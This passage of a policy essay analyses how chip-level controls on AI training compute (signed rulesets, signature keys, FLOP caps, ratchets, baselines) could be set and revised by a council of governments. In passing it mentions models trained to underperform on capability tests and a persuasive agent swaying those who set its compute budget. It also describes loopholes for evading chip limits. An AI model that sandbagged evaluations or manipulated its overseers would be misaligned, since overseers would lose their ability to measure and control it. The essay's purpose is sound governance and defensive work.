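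A more ambitious remedy is to number the signatures. Each government's private key would sit in its own guarantee processor, which would add a serial number or time stamp to everything it signed and keep a record. If a government had already signed version 43 for July to September, the processor would not sign an extension of version 42 for the same months. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to future research.

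Backups may be the difficult detail. If a fire destroyed a government's only signing device, the council could never again reach five signatures, and Petrie recommends keeping several copies of important keys in different places. But two devices that don't share a record could sign conflicting files. Linking the devices would prevent this as long as the link worked, but a government that wanted to cheat could cut it.

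Dalrymple's disclosure requirement suggests another approach, in which chips would reject any update or extension that lacked proof of an entry in a public log, much as web browsers already check that website certificates appear in public logs. A government could still sign an extension of version 42, but its rivals would be able to see that it had. The log's operators would need to be independent of the signers, and an isolated chip could not easily check that the log it received matched everyone else's.

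Whether a government would take the risk of cheating depends on what it expects to gain. Aarne and Petrie model two rivals who each value the agreement at 1, winning an AI race at 1.5, and losing it at 0. They assume a 10% chance that a race ends in a catastrophe, also worth 0. Cheating then pays only if

1.5 × 0.9 × (chance that the cheater wins) > 1,

which requires a chance of winning above 74%. A secret extension that inspectors discovered within weeks probably wouldn't give anyone such good odds. One that lasted a year might, particularly since the rival's chips would still be enforcing the lower limit. The result is also sensitive to the invented values. If winning is worth 2 instead of 1.5, a 56% chance is enough.

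### Repairs and policy changes

Some updates fix how a threshold is enforced without changing the threshold itself. Suppose a researcher discovers that owners can reset the FLOP counter by switching a chip off in a certain way. The limit is still 10^25 FLOP, but anyone who knows the trick can exceed it. The council needs to repair the firmware within days and shouldn't have to renegotiate the limit to do so.

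Other repairs are harder to classify. Suppose the firmware fails to count operations in a new 4-bit number format, and engineers correct it. The council may consider this a repair because it always meant to count every operation, but a developer who has planned next year's training around 4-bit arithmetic will consider it a large cut in the limit. Aarne and Petrie expect that firmware will need patches just to keep implementing the spirit of the agreed rules, but the council's members may disagree about that spirit.

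Keeping the limit in a separate signed file settles some of these cases, because chips could accept an urgent repair with fewer signatures if that file stayed the same. But new firmware could still read "10^25" from the file and stop the run at 10^24. Testers could check for this by running the same workloads before and after the repair. If the only runs that now stop earlier are those that exploited the flaw, the update is probably a repair. The 4-bit correction would fail this test because it would also stop runs by developers who had done nothing improper.

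No member of the council is a good candidate to make the decision. The chip maker understands the code best but may want to delay a costly repair or call a commercial change urgent. A government that benefits from the flaw may insist that the repair is a policy change and so needs its signature. A technical panel with engineers from rival states seems better placed, provided it publishes its reasons and test results. Council members could challenge the panel's decision once the repair was running, so that a challenge wouldn't leave the flaw unfixed.

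If a challenge to a repair succeeded, the council would have to issue a third version of the firmware that fixed the flaw and reversed the panel's other changes. Rollback protection prevents chips from returning to the earlier version, which also still has the flaw.

Security repairs are also the strongest reason to keep licenses short. Once the council publishes a repair, owners can compare the old and new firmware and work out the flaw. The council could withhold the details for a while, as software companies often do, but the repaired code would still give a skilled engineer a strong hint. With a 90-day license, a dishonest owner could then exploit the flaw for up to three months. Because the council can't recall licenses it has already issued, it has to choose a length suited to an emergency before one occurs. A three-month delay might be acceptable for a planned change in the limit,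 but it looks much too long for a flaw that disables the limit entirely.

### Keys that nobody can replace

Each of these steps requires the chip to recognize a genuine signature. If designers wire the public keys for that check into the chip's circuitry, as Petrie proposes, nobody can replace those keys.

A public key is safe to publish only because deriving the private key from it is too difficult. In the earlier RSA example, the public key was the pair 3 and 33, and the private key was 7. Anyone who notices that 33 is 3 × 11 can subtract 1 from each factor and multiply the results to get 20. The private key is 7 because 3 × 7 is 21, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 20. Real RSA keys are secure because nobody knows a practical way to factor numbers hundreds of digits long. A large enough quantum computer could do it, and could also break ECDSA, the elliptic-curve signature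 method in Petrie's main design.

If someone broke the signature method, they could sign a ruleset that set no limit, and every chip would accept it. Dividing authority among five governments wouldn't help if all five used the same method, because the attacker could work out all five private keys from the public ones. The attacker could also sign unlimited licenses, or a false update that locked every chip.

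Petrie, Aarne and Dalrymple anticipated part of this danger in their 2025 work on flexHEG. Petrie and Aarne recommended post-quantum signatures, which rely on problems that quantum computers are not known to solve efficiently, and said that AI might speed up the development of quantum computers. Dalrymple wanted fast post-quantum circuitry on the chip from the start, because owners might need it before the hardware wore out.

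AI has since become a more direct threat to cryptography. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses have always existed because they are in the underlying mathematics. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency. Both companies now plan to move their systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, years earlier than they intended.

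They did not name the affected algorithms or publish their methods, so a chip designer can't tell whether the findings apply to the signatures that protect firmware. That uncertainty is a good reason not to rely on the older methods alone when choosing a key that will stay in silicon for the life of a chip.

Three days earlier, the NSA (2026), the US agency that helps secure the government's most sensitive networks, had advised the owners of those networks to speed up their own move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. It singled out firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust, the built-in keys and circuits that a device uses to check its firmware. According to *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (gHale, 2026), the agency warned that these may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase and that some owners may have to replace the hardware. Keenan Skelly, a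 security executive quoted in the same article, said that patches can't make such equipment post-quantum.

New purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from January 1, 2027 (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). That rule doesn't generally cover AI chips in commercial data centers. A company that buys these chips now may still be relying on their built-in keys well into the 2030s.

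Switching to a post-quantum method is sensible, but making the new key permanent too would be a mistake. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported in July that one of the company's models had helped researchers significantly weaken HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature method. No production system was affected. In late November, Anthropic published separate results that weakened the mathematics behind ML-DSA, one of NIST's post-quantum signature standards. Otto reports that the company saw no practical break but had become somewhat less confident in the standard's long-term security.

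Petrie suggests mixing methods on each chip, so that some security blocks use ECDSA, others use post-quantum signatures, and a few use no public keys. An attacker would then have to defeat several unrelated kinds of protection. For ruleset updates, the council could require every member to sign each file with two methods based on different mathematics, so that a forger would have to break both.

One of the two could be a hash-based signature, which depends on very little mathematics. To prepare to sign a single yes-or-no answer, the signer picks two long random numbers and publishes the hash of each. To sign "yes", the signer reveals the first number, and anyone can hash it and compare the result with the published hash. To change the answer to "no", a forger would have to find the number behind the other hash. Practical versions combine many of these pairs, which makes the signatures large.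 Their size hardly matters for a ruleset that changes a few times a year, but it would be more of a burden for a provider that signed millions of licenses.

If the keys are in memory that the guarantee processor can rewrite, the council can replace them with a signed update. The update lists the new public keys, the chips accept both sets for a few months, and a later update removes the old ones. Chips that were offline during the changeover would need to install the updates in order. Since whoever can replace the keys can also replace the council, a key update should need at least as many signatures as any other update.

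The council has to replace the key before anyone breaks the old signature method. After that, an attacker could also sign a key replacement, and the chips couldn't distinguish it from the council's. One precaution is to create a reserve key that uses a different method and store only the hash of its public key on the chip. The council would keep the public key secret until it was needed, so an attacker couldn't use it to derive the private key. The chip would still need circuitry or firmware to check the reserve method's signatures, and its designers would have to include this before knowing which method would fail.

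## Rules for when and how far a threshold may change

A council that can sign an update and get it onto every chip must still decide when to change the threshold and by how much. If its members negotiate every change from scratch, the threshold will usually be out of date, so they could agree on a procedure in advance. They could also rule out some changes permanently, as many chip buyers would want.

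### The cost of a slow decision

Suppose five governments notice that better training methods have made a 10^26 FLOP cap too loose. They take 12 months to agree on a lower cap, and installing it on the chips takes another three. If the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months, then by the end of those 15 months a developer under the old cap can get results that would have taken about 3.7 × 10^26 FLOP when the talks began (15/8 = 1.875 halvings, and 2^1.875 ≈ 3.7). With a four-month halving time, the figure is about 13 × 10^26 FLOP.

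Most of this growth happens during the talks. If the governments agreed on the first day, effective compute would grow during the three-month installation by a factor of only 1.3 at the slower rate or 1.7 at the faster one.

Delay also affects how far the cap should fall. With an eight-month halving time, a cap of about 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP would restore the original level of capability on the day it takes effect. But if the next revision also takes 15 months, that cap will be 3.7 times too loose by the time the governments replace it. To stay at or below the original level until then, they would have to cut the cap to about 7.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is much stricter than necessary at first. Members who disagree about the risk will probably disagree about this margin too.

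### Five ways to decide

| Method | Inputs | Who could manipulate them | If the estimate is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled review | Research on efficiency, chips and risks | Developers who withhold data, and officials who pick convenient studies | The error lasts until the next review |
| Automatic formula | A halving time and a start date | Whoever negotiates the halving time | The error grows every month |
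| Share of the largest run | The size of the largest training run | The leading developer, by padding or hiding a run | The limit is off by the same factor |
| Capability tests | Test results for recent models | Developers who train models to do badly on the tests | The cap stays too high after a missed danger, or falls needlessly after a false alarm |
| Discretion within a range | Officials' judgment | Anyone who can lobby or pressure the officials | The range limits the error until the right number falls outside it |

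A scheduled review is the easiest rule to negotiate, because members only have to agree on a date. With annual reviews, effective compute under the cap grows 2.8-fold between reviews if the halving time is eight months, and eightfold if it is four. If members can't agree at a review, the old number stays, so a developer who prefers it has a reason to keep its efficiency data private. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, propose adjusting the EU's threshold through regular reviews combined with continuing assessment by regulators and expert groups.

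An automatic formula avoids the deadlock. The members agree once on a starting cap and a halving time, and each chip uses its secure clock to work out the current cap. Nobody has to sign or install anything, and the cap keeps falling even if talks break down. Members who want a looser cap then have to persuade the others to act, rather than just wait as they could under ordinary negotiation.

Errors in the assumed halving time compound. If the formula assumes eight months and the true figure is four, the cap will be eight times too loose after two years and 64 times too loose after four. If the true figure is 12 months, the cap will be twice as strict as intended after two years and four times as strict after four. Gundlach and colleagues suggested that tight caps might slow the discovery of better methods, in which case a formula fitted to past progress would lower the cap too far. Even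 an accurate formula needs a stopping point, because after ten years of eight-month halvings, a 10^26 FLOP cap would have fallen to about 3 × 10^21, which a single H100-class chip could reach in five weeks.

A threshold can be set relative to the largest current models instead of being halved on a schedule. For example, a council could require a license for any training run bigger than a tenth of the largest so far. If the largest used 3 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 3 × 10^25. The leading developer could raise it to 10^26 by continuing a finished run to 10^27 FLOP, even if the extra training brought little benefit, and so free its own smaller projects from the license. It could also hide a large run, which would keep the threshold low for its rivals.

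Tying the threshold to the previous year's largest run fails as a hard cap. If nobody may exceed a tenth of the previous year's largest run, the cap falls from 3 × 10^25 FLOP in the first year to 3 × 10^24 in the second and 3 × 10^23 in the third. If the cap equals the previous year's largest run, it can never rise.

Capability tests measure what regulators care about. Suppose a test shows that a model trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP can guide an amateur through making a dangerous pathogen. The council then knows, without estimating any halving time, that a cap of 10^26 FLOP is too high for this danger. It doesn't know how far to lower the cap, because the developer may have used more compute than the ability required.

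Tests can only be run once there is a model to test, however, and by then the dangerous ability may already exist. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that training compute is the most suitable metric for choosing which models deserve scrutiny, partly because regulators can measure it early and outsiders can verify it.

Chips could narrow this gap by running tests during training. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a guarantee processor could require a test at regular intervals and block further training if the developer skipped it or the model scored above a set level. The developer would never see the questions, which would make it harder to train a model to fail them, and the evaluator would never see the model's parameters. But Petrie and colleagues doubt that, at least at first, engineers can define many safety properties precisely enough for a chip to check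 them automatically when the developer may be trying to cheat.

Letting officials change the threshold within a preset range is the quickest method, since a small group can act without reopening the whole agreement. But it only works until the threshold reaches the end of the range. If officials may set the cap anywhere from 10^25 to 10^27 FLOP and start at 10^26, and the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, they will reach the bottom of the range in about 27 months if they hold capability constant. With a four-month halving time, they will reach it in about 13 months. To lower the cap further, they need the larger majority that sets the range.

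Developers can also distort the FLOP count, whichever method the council uses to set the cap. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) examine loopholes in legal compute thresholds, including fine-tuning an existing model, expanding one into a larger model, and reusing one to train another. Petrie and colleagues describe another problem with mixture-of-experts systems, which send each question to one or more of several specialized networks. A developer could train each network separately and keep it under the cap, and the chips could not easily detect that the networks belonged together. Smaller networks should perform worse, so a cap would still have some effect if the council set it low enough to account for this.

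### The EU's number and California's

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", which bring extra obligations, if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. Article 51 directs the European Commission to amend that number when necessary, for reasons such as algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware. The Commission can do this without a new law, but the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can block an amendment within three months, or six if either extends the period.

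The Commission has had this power for more than two years without using it. MLex, a regulatory news service, reported that the Commission would tell member states at a meeting on September 18, 2025 about its plan to update the threshold. An internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that in April 2026 the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, even though observers expected tens of models to pass 10^25 FLOP within months.

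The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* reproduces the law as it stood on July 27, 2026, with the threshold still at 10^25. Lawmakers had amended other parts of the act by then. The Commission does not appear to have changed the number, or published a formal review of it, by early December 2026. That was more than 14 months after the September meeting, about as long as the delay in the worked example. The Commission, however, can adopt a new number without getting every government to agree.

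France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, according to MLex, but better training methods are a reason to lower it. Article 51 allows either change because it requires only that the threshold "reflect the state of the art". That could mean raising it to keep up with the largest models or lowering it to catch smaller models that have become as capable as the large ones of 2023.

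An outdated threshold does less harm in the AI Act than it would on a chip. The Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. A chip would not restrict that model if it only counted operations.

California gave its administrators less power over the threshold. SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Each year, the state's Department of Technology must recommend to the legislature whether and how to update the definition, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) gives January 1, 2027 as the deadline for the first recommendations.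 As of early December 2026, the definition apparently still stood at 10^26.

If the department recommends a change on the last permitted day, the legislature could pass a bill during 2027, and under California's usual timetable it would take effect on January 1, 2028, 12 months after the recommendation. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have had a state agency update the definition itself through annual regulations, according to LegiPlex, but Newsom vetoed it in 2024. The department will have reason to review the threshold, since JD Supra cites a projection that around 30 models will exceed 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by the beginning of 2030.

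Neither law imposes a consequence for inaction. A chip agreement could impose one by combining a review with a formula, so that the cap would drop by a set amount on a fixed date each year unless the council first voted for a different number. The formula would only have to be roughly right for a year at a time.

### What buyers want promised

Better training methods are a reason to keep tightening a cap, but a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on chips will want to know that nobody can restrict the chips further after it has paid. If the compute needed to reach a given capability halves every eight months, holding capability constant for four years means cutting the cap from 10^26 to about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP. A cluster of 10,000 chips that once needed 116 days to reach the cap would then reach it in less than two days.

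If the estimate of the halving time is right, the owner can still use the chips to train a model as capable as the best one the original cap allowed, and for far less money. But the owner loses the benefit of every later improvement in methods, which many buyers would think they had paid for, while competitors with ungoverned chips keep it.

Dalrymple's original plan for flexHEG addressed such worries by letting each ruleset restrict what later rulesets could contain. A ruleset could, for example, prevent any later update from forcing chips to report on their owners. Petrie and colleagues think this is probably infeasible in early versions. Engineers would need a formal language for writing rules, exact definitions of terms such as "backdoor" and "phoning home" in that language, and a permanent layer of firmware that checked every update against those restrictions. They would have to get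 that layer right the first time. The people who set the rules might also be unwilling to limit their own future choices.

### Rules that can only loosen

A promise about a single number is easier to enforce. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a ratchet, under which rules can only become more permissive. For a training cap, the chip would compare the new cap with the current one, accepting a file that raised it from 10^26 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP and rejecting one that lowered it to 5 × 10^25. The council could get much the same result by leaving updates voluntary.

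A ratchet that compares only the old and new caps can miss a cut in a developer's allowance. A file could double the cap but count each 8-bit operation four times, which would halve the allowance of a developer who used 8-bit arithmetic. To prevent this, the ratchet would also have to freeze the counting method, but then the council could not correct the method when a new number format appeared.

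A ratchet reassures buyers by preventing the council from responding to better methods. The council also couldn't add a new kind of restriction if later evidence showed one was needed. Where the ratchet relies on voluntary updates, the council couldn't make owners repair firmware that failed to block something it should.

Barring anyone from lowering a threshold makes more sense if the first rules are very strict. The flexHEG report describes a scenario in which a major AI incident convinces governments that the risks are real but leaves them unsure how large they are. New chips would block every workload above a moderate FLOP threshold, and later updates would add exceptions for particular kinds of work. The first chips would go to data centers that only run approved models. Research would move onto the new chips gradually, after a pause in frontier development. Even then, better methods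 could eventually make workloads below the initial threshold dangerous, and nobody could lower the threshold to block them.

The council would still have one indirect way to encourage updates. Chips used to develop advanced models could block the transfer of those models to any chip that couldn't prove it had newer firmware. An owner who kept the old version would lose access to new models but could still use the chip for everything else.

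### A fallback that nobody can repair

A baseline ruleset, the fixed fallback for when a chip's current rules expire, guarantees owners some minimum use of their chips, but it doesn't prevent the current rules from changing. If it permitted any work on a small cluster, the chips would have to confirm that the cluster was small and had only slow links to the outside. Petrie and colleagues suggest also allowing specific workloads that an authority has signed as safe, such as running one approved model with its safeguards on. If the most popular models had such signatures, chips that only ran them might never need an operating license.

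Somebody would have to control those signatures. A state that could sign its own workloads might get around the common rules. An approval that nobody can withdraw is also risky, because people may discover a model's dangers only long after its release.

The size of the guaranteed minimum is just as hard to choose. Petrie and Aarne point out that a generous minimum leaves little to govern, while a very low one is almost the same as none. Even a well-chosen minimum becomes more generous over time. One hundred chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, can do about 3 × 10^24 FLOP in a year. If the computing needed for a given result halves every eight months, then four years later a year's computing on the same chips could achieve what would originally have taken 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

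A bug in the baseline would be worse than this drift. Suppose owners discover that they can make one cluster of 10,000 chips look like a hundred separate clusters of 100. They could let their current ruleset expire, drop to the baseline and train with no cap. Any owner can reach the baseline by waiting, so the bug would let them avoid every stricter rule the council has signed. The council could publish a repair, but the owners who benefit from the bug would have no reason to install it.

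Petrie and Aarne call this a major downside, and it seems a good reason to leave baselines out of the first chips, where engineers are most likely to make mistakes. Their own version of the fallback would limit the damage by partly slowing the chip. If the baseline ran chips at a tenth of normal speed, the disguised cluster would need more than three years to complete a 10^26 FLOP run, but honest owners would also be limited to that speed whenever the governments failed to agree.

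### A ceiling over an adjustable budget

Designers can also restrict how far the revisers may loosen a limit. In *Resourced Authority*, Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026) propose an adjustable compute budget for AI agents already in use, rather than for training runs. In each period, people whom an agent affects pay to support or oppose its operation. Their net support determines how much computing the agent's next license allows, up to a maximum that the guarantee processor enforces in hardware. Safety evaluations set that maximum, and no amount of support can raise it.

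The scheme favors broad support over wealth by adding the square roots of the payments on each side and squaring the total. Five supporters who pay 4 each count for (2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2)^2 = 100, while one opponent who pays 36 counts for 36. The main problem that Chandra and colleagues leave open is that a persuasive agent might influence the people who decide its budget.

A chip could accept any signed cap on training compute up to a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP wired permanently into its circuitry. Even a thief who stole every council member's key couldn't authorize a larger run. The ceiling wouldn't reassure owners, since the council could still set the cap as low as it liked.

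Like any fixed cap, the ceiling would also protect less against a reckless council each year. The largest training runs would reach it in about a year if they used 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 2026 and grew 3.5-fold annually. Their developers would then need different chips, even if regulators were willing to license the runs. A chipmaker would probably insist on a much higher ceiling, which would protect the public less.

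### Promises with an end date

Permanent promises cause most of these difficulties, and buyers may not need them. Petrie and Aarne use an estimate that a generation of chips stops being useful for frontier development 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor's launch. A four-year promise would cover much of the period when a new limit could hurt the owner most.

Petrie and colleagues describe one form of temporary promise, the binding commitment. An owner chooses to put its chips under a ruleset for a fixed time, can't back out early, and can prove the commitment to others. Rival developers or states could each commit on condition that the others did. They would renew well before the commitments expired, so that anyone planning to leave would give the others some warning. A chip can't easily enforce a condition about other people's chips, but the parties could take turns, each committing a portion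 of its chips per round. Owners would face only the restrictions they had accepted, but the council would have to persuade them again each time it wanted a lower cap.

A council that wanted to keep the power to tighten the cap could instead promise to limit how fast it would do so. Chips sold in 2027 might accept cuts no faster than one halving every 12 months until 2031. Each chip would check a proposed cap against the lowest value permitted on that date and reject anything lower, so buyers could plan for the worst case before buying. If the cap needed to halve every eight months, one that fell at the maximum speed would be twice as high as it should be after two years, while one that never changed would be eight times as high. After four years, the first would be four times as high as it should be and the second 64 times.

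The council might also discover a danger that requires a much larger cut at once. It could keep the right to make such a cut if both it and the owner sign, and pay the owner to consent. An owner who refused the money could keep training under the old schedule, so the governments would also need a legal way to stop the run.
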